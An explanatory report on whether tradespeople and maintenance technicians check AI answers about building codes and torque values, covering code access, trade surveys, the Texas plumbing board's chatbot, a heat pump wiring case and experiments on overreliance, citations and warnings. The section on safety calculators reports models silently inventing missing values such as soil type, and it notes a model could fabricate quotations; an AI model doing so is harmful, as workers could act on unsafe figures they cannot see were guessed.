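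The free residential codes are model versions without local amendments, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Free Building Code Access*. The New Hampshire State Fire Marshal's Office links to NFPA's free texts on its *National Fire Protection Association Codes & Standards* page and notes that the state adopted them with some changes. Some plumbers can find their local code more easily, because IAPMO, the association behind the Uniform Plumbing Code, lists separate codes for Houston, Seattle and several states on its page of codes to read online.

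Codes also refer to other organisations' standards, which builders may have to follow too. UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of codes, lets anyone with an account read such standards and charges for its AI tools. ASTM, which writes and sells technical standards, sued UpCodes for copying them. *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) summarises an appeals court's preliminary ruling that the copying was probably fair use. *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) describes a bill that would let publishers keep copyright in standards adopted into law if people can read them free online.

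The case involved ten standards cited in the 2018 building code, which is binding in Philadelphia. ASTM has since updated nine of them, but UpCodes still shows the older versions because the law refers to those. An AI system that gave a Philadelphia builder the newest version of a standard could therefore give the wrong one.

Reading a code is usually free, but convenient searching tends to cost money. For someone without a subscription, asking a free chatbot in ordinary words may be much easier than finding the passage, which gives them a reason to skip the code whether the chatbot answers the question or refers them to it.

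An AI could also refer users to someone they can call. According to IAPMO's *Uniform Plumbing Code* page, the association answers anyone's code questions for free and has a toll-free number. A plumber whose code book is at the office might find that more useful than a section number.

### How tradespeople look things up

The most detailed figures on lookups come from a survey that Bourne AI, a company promoting AI guidance for the trades, commissioned in May and June 2026. It covered 1,000 skilled-trade workers in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. According to Plumbing & Mechanical's *New Survey Reveals the Job Tradespeople Most Want AI to Solve* (2026), 60.5% get past a difficult task by asking a colleague or supervisor. About half of lookups take 16 minutes or more, compared with the six minutes that Korean aircraft technicians estimated. The survey covered lookups of every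 kind, so code questions may be quicker or slower.

When they can't get a fast answer, 28% go ahead on their own judgment. This is the survey's most useful figure for thinking about deferrals, because a deferral is also a reply without a fast answer. Suppose 28% of users guessed after a deferral and everyone else opened the code. With the same inputs as in the bolt example, deferring would have an expected harm of about 85, between the figures for a full answer from the accurate AI (45) and from the less accurate one (180). The real follow-through rate could be lower, since many of the other 72% would presumably ask a colleague. (A good colleague may be as useful as the book, of course.)

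Surveys of AI use give very different figures. Stanley Black & Decker, the parent company of the toolmaker DEWALT, published the lowest in *New DEWALT Study Identifies Emerging Gap Between AI Training in Trade Schools* (2026). The highest is from UpCodes' *The State of AI in AEC* (2026), which covers architecture, engineering and construction. Housecall Pro, which sells software to home-service businesses, also surveyed its market.

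| Survey sponsor | Who answered | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| DEWALT | 2,481 people in US construction, 70% of them trade workers | 8% in day-to-day work |
| Bourne AI | 1,000 skilled-trade workers in the US and Europe | About a third have tried a consumer chatbot on the job |
| Housecall Pro | 248 US home-service professionals | 48% actively use AI |
| UpCodes | 889 architects, engineers, contractors and owners | 81% at least once a month |

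These figures don't necessarily conflict. Bourne AI's figure would include someone who tried ChatGPT twice, but DEWALT's would not. UpCodes recruited partly from its own users and included many desk workers. Housecall Pro's respondents used AI for customer messages, estimates, marketing and reporting, and a plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices may never ask it about pipe sizes. All four sponsors sell to the people they surveyed, and at least three benefit if AI looks popular.

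The closest figure for electricians and plumbers comes from Bourne AI's building services group, which also includes heating and facilities work. In that group, 42% said they already used consumer AI on the job. Results for single trades can be based on very few respondents. The automotive group had only 44, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Labour Survey*.

*Technicians Want Training, Worry About Deregulation* (Hounsell, 2026) reports on a survey by NFPA, a standards body, of 512 US workers in fields from electrical work to healthcare and education. Most expected AI use to grow a lot during 2026, and many thought better training should come first. Their expectations about the industry don't show how often anyone asks AI about the code. NFPA isn't a neutral party on AI, because it had recently added an assistant called CASI to its paid platform, according to Contractor's *NFPA Survey Flags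 AI Readiness, Labor Shortages, and Code Rollbacks*.

In the UpCodes survey, 45% of respondents named uncertainty about accuracy as a barrier to using AI. The researchers who disliked ChatGPT's errors but used it anyway show that people can have this concern and still act on an unchecked answer. Others may not know there is much to check. *January AI Reality Check* (2026), from the sheet-metal contractors' association SMACNA, cites an unnamed study in which 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up its answer in a database. Those respondents may not have been tradespeople, but a plumber who believed this would have little reason to look up the answer again.

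### A plumbing board's chatbot

In April 2026 the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners, which licenses the state's plumbers, released Ask Kevin+, a chatbot for plumbers and the public. The previous version mainly handled licensing questions, but the new one also answers technical questions about the code, according to the board's *The TSBPE Empowers Ask Kevin Chatbot with Deep Plumbing Code Expertise* (2026). The board says the chatbot's training data includes code adoptions and amendments for more than 300 Texas municipalities, federal construction safety rules and the state's accessibility standards. Users can upload a photograph of an installation, which the chatbot relates to sections of the code.

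The chatbot on the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners' *Ask Kevin+* page links to official code chapters. It reminds users to verify requirements with their local inspector and municipality before starting, and tells them that a licensed plumber must do the work. The board also notes on the page that digital systems can occasionally be inaccurate.

As the board describes it, Ask Kevin+ mostly gives sourced answers with a caveat and leaves only the final confirmation to the inspector. The announcement doesn't mention any kind of code question that the chatbot declines to answer.

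The board's publicity may weaken the reminder. The board promotes the chatbot as an "inspector in a pocket" and stresses that plumbers in high-pressure situations need answers immediately. A plumber who takes that literally may wonder why they should call a real inspector. And if the same reminder comes with every reply, plumbers can't tell from it which answers are doubtful. The reminder would be more informative if it included whether the system has the amendments for the plumber's town, since plumbers outside the 300 municipalities have more reason to call.

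Many plumbers may also expect the inspector to catch any mistake. Inspection is safer than no check, but it happens after the pipe is in, and inspectors can miss things too.

The board encourages homeowners to photograph finished plumbing and ask whether it meets the code. A wrong answer could leave a fault in place or start a dispute with a plumber who did the job properly. Homeowners are less able than plumbers to judge the linked chapter, so the inspector is probably the more useful source for them.

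The Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners says the original chatbot averaged 60 to 100 conversations a day, and it had earlier reported nearly 20,000 conversations in less than a year. The published figures don't show how many users followed the reminder and opened a code chapter or called an inspector.

Usage figures for the International Code Council's paid assistant have the same gap. Users had asked it more than 45,000 questions by March 2025, according to the council's slides (International Code Council, 2025). The assistant has users select their codes before they ask, which solves part of the edition problem if they know which edition applies.

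### A heat pump circuit

Gass, in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, describes how an AI tool helped design the wiring for a two-unit heat pump system in a real house. A label on each outdoor unit gives two limits. The *minimum circuit ampacity* is the least current the wires must be able to carry, and the *maximum overcurrent protection* is the largest breaker allowed. For the larger unit these were 22 and 30 amperes. The table shows how the design changed. (Lower wire gauge numbers mean thicker wire.)

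| | AI's first answer | AI's revised answer | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller unit, breaker | 20 A | 25 A | 25 A |
| Larger unit, breaker | 25 A | 30 A | 30 A |
| Copper wire, both units | 12 gauge | 10 gauge | 10 gauge |
| Wiring type | NM-B cable | THHN/THWN-2 | THHN/THWN-2 |

Gass read the code to mean that the wire in the first answers was too thin and the cable type was unsuitable for the outdoor part of the circuit. The AI also sometimes suggested single-pole breakers, but a 240-volt circuit needs a two-pole breaker that disconnects both live wires. It corrected these points when the designer asked it to justify the wire size against the code's tables, or told it the voltage and that the equipment was outdoors.

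The revised answers match the final design, but the designer had to know what to ask. An apprentice who didn't know that wet locations need different wire would have had no reason to ask about it. An answer that only pointed to the relevant code article would also have left a gap, because the largest permitted breaker was printed on the unit. That label is an unusually convenient primary source, since the electrician only has to look at it.

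This is one case, which Gass used to illustrate a way of teaching, not to measure accuracy. The paper doesn't name the AI tool or say when the designer used it, and the dialogue is a reconstruction. In the text, the AI first suggests a 30-ampere breaker for the smaller unit, which is above the manufacturer's limit, but the paper's table gives 20. Gass also justifies the thicker wire by adding 25% to the minimum circuit ampacity. Manufacturers normally include that margin in the figure on the label, so the paper may have counted it twice. If so, the design is only more cautious than necessary, but the error shows that a person checking an AI against the code can misread the code too.

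### Calculators that fill in missing numbers

Tradespeople can also ask a chatbot to write a small program, such as a calculator for checking whether a trench needs shoring. In April 2026, Uddin tested such programs for construction safety in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, using three models: GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No real workers took part; another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a hurried foreman or a worker with little technical background. One foreman-style request was for a quick app to check whether a 15-foot trench needed a shield.

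Each of the three models wrote a program for every request, making 450 programs in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each program used a made-up value for missing safety information instead of warning the user. For example, a program might assume the most stable type of soil when the user hadn't mentioned the soil. Gemini found this in 64.7% of the programs written for the manager's requests, 82.0% for the foreman's and 87.3% for the worker's. The difference between the foreman and the worker could be due to chance.

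Uddin concludes that informal, stressed wording makes models more likely to invent values, but the experiment can't establish that. The worker's requests left out important values by design, while the manager's were supposed to include them, so the models may have invented more for the worker because more was missing. To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would have to send the same facts in both formal and hurried language.

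The instructions to the models were a bigger problem. Uddin told them to fill in "realistic test variables" for any missing information and forbade programs that ask the user for input. The models were therefore partly following orders when they invented a soil type, and they couldn't write a program that asked for it. An ordinary chatbot might well have asked. (The scoring guide also has the definitions of "true" and "false" for this measure the wrong way round, presumably a slip in the write-up.)

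A second finding, which depends less on who was asking, is that 45.3% of the 384 programs that ran without crashing got the safety rules wrong, according to the same AI judge. Two software developers scored 90 of the programs and mostly agreed with the judge, but they weren't described as safety specialists. A foreman would see a working calculator and a plausible result, with no section number to look up. To check the result, they would have to find the rule and redo the calculation.

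All three models were old and inexpensive by late 2026, so their error rates are probably a poor guide to those of the leading models. Even a much better model would need the user to describe the soil if the message didn't mention it.

### What a trial would have to record

None of these surveys or tests randomly gave tradespeople either a full answer or a referral to the code and then recorded whether they opened it. The surveys show roughly how many people use AI for something at work and how they say they get unstuck, but not how many ask about the code, what kind of reply they get, or what they do next, including whether they check the answer.

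Ask Kevin+ would be a convenient place for such a trial because it already links to the code chapters. For questions where a short delay is safe, the board could give half of users an answer with a link and the other half only the link, then count how many in each group opened the chapter. Click counts would leave out plumbers who called the inspector or opened a paper code book, so the board would need to ask users about that afterwards. Ideally, it would also compare how often the two groups' work passed inspection.

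## Answer formats and tools that get more people to check

A designer who wants a technician to check an AI's torque figure of 38 Nm before tightening a bolt can make the check quicker, change what appears next to the number, delay the number or reword the warning. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with people recruited online who solved mazes, swapped ingredients in meals or read news articles. Most experiments measured how often people accepted wrong answers, and few counted how many opened a source.

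### Making the check easier than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking one takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

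People who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, which were on a 50-by-50 grid, but the route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. People can solve a small maze almost at a glance, so the route saves them little effort. In a large maze, tracing a line is much easier than searching for the way out.

People who got the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no route. A bare reference such as "task 55-10-04, step 6" is probably more like the list, because the technician still has to find the step.

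In a small follow-up, the researchers made the AI's mistakes more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Together they saw only about 45 wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be a few percent. The program could colour the route only because it had information on where the AI had gone wrong. A tool that searches manuals could do something similar by comparing the number in its reply with the number in the line it quotes and marking any mismatch. That wouldn't help if the quoted line was for a different aircraft.

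People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain, accepting fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the technician checks only if their own expected loss is larger than the lookup cost.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. This pattern supports their argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and it is easier to judge that an explanation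 "allows verification" once you know that it worked.

Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. A passage from a trusted source is a rare exception. For example, a sentence from a good encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. A torque value can be checked the same way, so a quoted line from the manual should help more than a paragraph about vibration and thread friction.

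A quotation can still leave out what the technician needs to compare. Fok and Weld imagine someone looking for the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing the route to one exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to work out the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest route to each exit would help, they predict. If the torque depends on the serial number, the equivalent would be to quote the rows for both serial number ranges, so the technician can see which applies. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

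Effort also affects whether people take physical precautions. In McKenna's undergraduate thesis, *Warning compliance* (1988), people did a chemistry task with a warning to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. The behaviour of one other person in the room also raised or lowered compliance, whether the effort was large or small. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) reports the same effect with one companion and with the majority of a larger group. A link that opens the right page may therefore be less likely to get an apprentice to check it if their colleagues never open the manual.

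### A whole document, three passages or an AI's verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of material a system could offer to help people check an answer. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants had to mark each answer correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third saw a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

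| | Full article | Three passages | AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accepted wrong answers (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The fourth row follows from the two above it and the 30% share of wrong answers, so it is approximate.)

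The small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the kinds of error differed greatly. People who saw the AI's verdict rarely rejected a right answer, but they accepted well over half of the wrong ones. People who saw passages rejected about four in five wrong answers and about one in six right ones.

In maintenance, wrongly doubting an answer usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because a technician who doubts 38 Nm loses only a few minutes with the manual, while accepting it when it is wrong leaves a bolt at the wrong torque. With the inputs from the bolt example and an AI that is right 95% of the time, these rates imply an expected harm of about 10 with passages, 13 with the full document and 30 with a verdict. This assumes that everyone who rejects an answer then finds the right value.

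Another reason those figures are optimistic is that Irons and colleagues excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the material. The experiment therefore shows how well each kind of material works for people who look at it, but gives little evidence of how many would.

The experiment also put AI verdicts at a disadvantage. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer it was given, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway. A model told to look for errors might do much better, and so might a stronger one, since this was a fairly small open-weight model. The result is still a good reason not to treat a chatbot's argument for its own answer, such as a torque value, as a check.

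The best material also depended on the question. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with the AI's verdict, and perhaps slightly better than those with passages. A quoted line may therefore be enough to check a torque value, but a technician who asks how to remove an antenna probably needs the whole procedure.

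### Where the sources appear

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of displaying the same sources. The study asked 372 people to use a chatbot to research a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. All four versions had numbered citations in the text, but the source details appeared in different places: in a list that people had to expand, on a card when they hovered over a citation, at the foot of each reply, or in a sidebar beside the sentence the source supported.

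| Display | Times people opened a source | Total reading time | Times people hovered over a source card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 4.5 | 69 s | 5.5 |
| Card on hovering | 1.2 | 23 s | 6.2 |
| Foot of the reply | 2.2 | 41 s | 26.0 |
| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 s | 33.1 |

The figures are averages per person for the whole session, in which the chatbot displayed about 26 citations. Even with the expandable list, people opened a source less than once per question they asked, although the researchers required each essay to cite at least four sources.

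People opened the most sources when the details were hidden, which is slightly surprising. They may have had to click to find out what a source was, while people with a sidebar could already see its title and a snippet. If the snippet gives the torque and the conditions for using it, a technician could check the number without opening the source.

The sidebar seems to have helped most when there was a lot to read. A language model scored the essays for critical thinking, and the scores of people with the sidebar rose as the chatbot displayed more citations. With few citations, they scored lower than people with the expandable list. An answer that gives a single torque value needs only one citation, so these results give little reason to build a sidebar for it. The display did not clearly affect how much people trusted the chatbot.

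He and Liu's experiment shows that convenience can lead people to read less. The hover card let people insert a citation and go straight back to writing, and those people spent the least time reading sources. He and Liu didn't plant errors in the answers, so the experiment can't show which display would help people catch a wrong number.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests, using what psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, and was right about what to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.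 Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed the suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% of those in the forcing designs. The share who chose the right ingredient was 8% with immediate suggestions and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot even with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

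Forcing people to think made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, and it made the system seem more complex. Average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and the differences could be due to chance. But the participants who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by its ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

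The benefit may also vary with how much a person enjoys mental effort, which the researchers measured as *need for cognition*. Both high and low scorers got better at spotting the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only high scorers clearly got better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Asking technicians to choose an answer before they see the AI's makes sense only if they have some basis for choosing. Someone who asks for a torque value may have no number in mind, and a forced guess could anchor them to a wrong one. It might be better for the AI to ask for the aircraft's serial number and the manual's revision before it gives a value. The technician would then have to look at the facts the answer depends on, and the AI could use them. This is an inference from the experiment, since Buçinca and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

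### Answers that stop one step short

A system can also imply its answer and let the user finish the reasoning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again.

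In the implied version of a logic question, the AI argued for one option without naming it. For the jar questions, it gave the steps of a calculation but left out the result. Other participants saw plain advice, advice with a standing disclaimer, or advice with its uncertain words highlighted. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
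|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

(For the jars, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following it.)

Implied answers reduced overreliance in both tasks, but in the jar task people also ignored much more good advice. Suppose people treated torque values like jar estimates and the AI was right 95% of the time. In 100 cases where they disagreed with it, they would ignore good advice about 23 more times and avoid bad advice once or twice more. That could still be worthwhile if they checked the manual each time, but not if they relied on memory.

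With the jars, people who got implied answers also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got it in plain form, relative to the time each had spent on their first answer. They rated the advice as less helpful too. Some may have decided that working out the result wasn't worth the trouble.

A deferral such as "See step 6" leaves the last step to the user, and some users will ignore the advice instead of looking up the step. Implying a torque value instead of stating it would be particularly bad, because the technician could get the arithmetic wrong and would have nothing to check the result against.

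### Disclaimers, specific warnings and exact pages

The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was the same for every answer and began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the logic questions, it was the only format that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and it added little reading time. It had no such effect on the questions about jars.

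Other general warnings have done less well. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students got diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. A warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often they took the advice. The difference may come from the task, from the wording (Bo and colleagues' disclaimer told people what to do and why), or from novelty, since each participant saw that disclaimer at most four times.

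A warning attached to one claim should in principle be more useful, because it shows people where to look. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting of this kind, and it reduced overreliance on the logic questions. But people rated this version lowest for accuracy and helpfulness, and on the logic questions they gained more confidence after wrong decisions than after right ones. The highlights marked words to which the model had assigned low probability, and a word can have low probability just because the same thing can be phrased in several ways. A technician who saw "Nm" highlighted could not tell from that whether 38 was right.

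Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions on three kinds of task and found that they helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. In the bolt example, the description might be "This tool sometimes reads the wrong row when a table covers several serial numbers." A technician could act on that, but a developer would have to test the tool to know whether it was true.

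None of these experiments tested a pointer to an exact page against a disclaimer or a specific warning. The closest evidence is a product-label experiment by Frantz, described in the University Record's *Product warning labels*. Frantz used a hidden camera to film people using drain cleaner and wood sealant in what they thought was a study of background music. Moving information from the safety section into the directions raised the share who read it from 48% to 82%. Explicit precautions also worked better than vague ones. More than twice as many people complied with "open a window" as with an instruction to use the product in a well-ventilated area.

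Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) write in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* that a warning works best close to the hazard in time and space, and should tell people what the hazard is, what it could do to them and how to avoid it. They cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. People are also more likely to notice and follow a warning they have to handle to use the product. By analogy, "Open step 6 and read the row for your serial number" directly under the torque value in an AI answer should work better than "Always consult official documentation" at the bottom of the screen.

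Any warning can lose its effect with repetition. *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls* draws on research into air-quality and weather alerts to describe how people eventually stop responding after many repeated or irrelevant warnings. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), frequent warnings about unlikely hazards destroy credibility, and users may suspect that the warnings exist to prevent lawsuits. Spoken warnings have the same problem, according to research summarised in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, so a voice assistant for technicians with their hands full would have to use them sparingly.

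People are likely to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer from an accurate AI, because a technician who checks every time will find nothing wrong on most days. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit they measured might not last in long-term use. They suggest varying the wording or showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. The second option seems better, because a reworded disclaimer would still appear mostly on correct answers.

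### The torque reply, rewritten

Here is a version of the torque reply that uses these findings. As before, all the details are invented.

> The torque is 38 Nm for serial numbers 1001 to 1450.
>
> Task 55-10-04, step 6, revision 12: "Torque the bracket bolts to 38 Nm with lubricated threads."
>
> Step 6 in the manual (link)
>
> Serial numbers from 1451 have a different torque. This value is not for dry threads. If your manual has a later revision, that revision takes precedence.

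The evidence for each part is uneven:

| Feature | Status | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| States the value | Tested, but on logic questions and jars | People ignored more good advice when they had to work out the answer |
| Quotes the line | Tested, but with news articles | People with passages caught far more wrong answers than people with an AI's verdict |
| Opens the page at the right step | Inferred | Easier checks reduced overreliance in mazes |
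| Names what would change the value | Inferred | Explicit instructions on product labels got more people to comply |
| Has no general disclaimer | Inferred | General warnings had mixed effects and may wear off |

The reply also doesn't explain why 38 Nm is a sensible torque, because explanations without a source made people accept more of Theta's wrong answers.

The quotation is probably the most useful part and also the riskiest. A technician who sees the manual's words may feel that the checking is done and never open the page, and so could miss a caution a few lines further down. If the language model writes the quotation, it can also invent one. The software should instead copy the line from the current manual, much as Jo's aviation system sends technicians to the certified page instead of paraphrasing it. It should also confirm that the number in the reply matches the number in the line.

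If the software can't find a matching line or doesn't have the serial number, the reply should leave out the torque value. It can still open the most likely task and show the technician which row to look for. Looking up the value this way would take much less effort than it would after a bare instruction to "check the manual", but nobody has yet measured how many technicians would do it.
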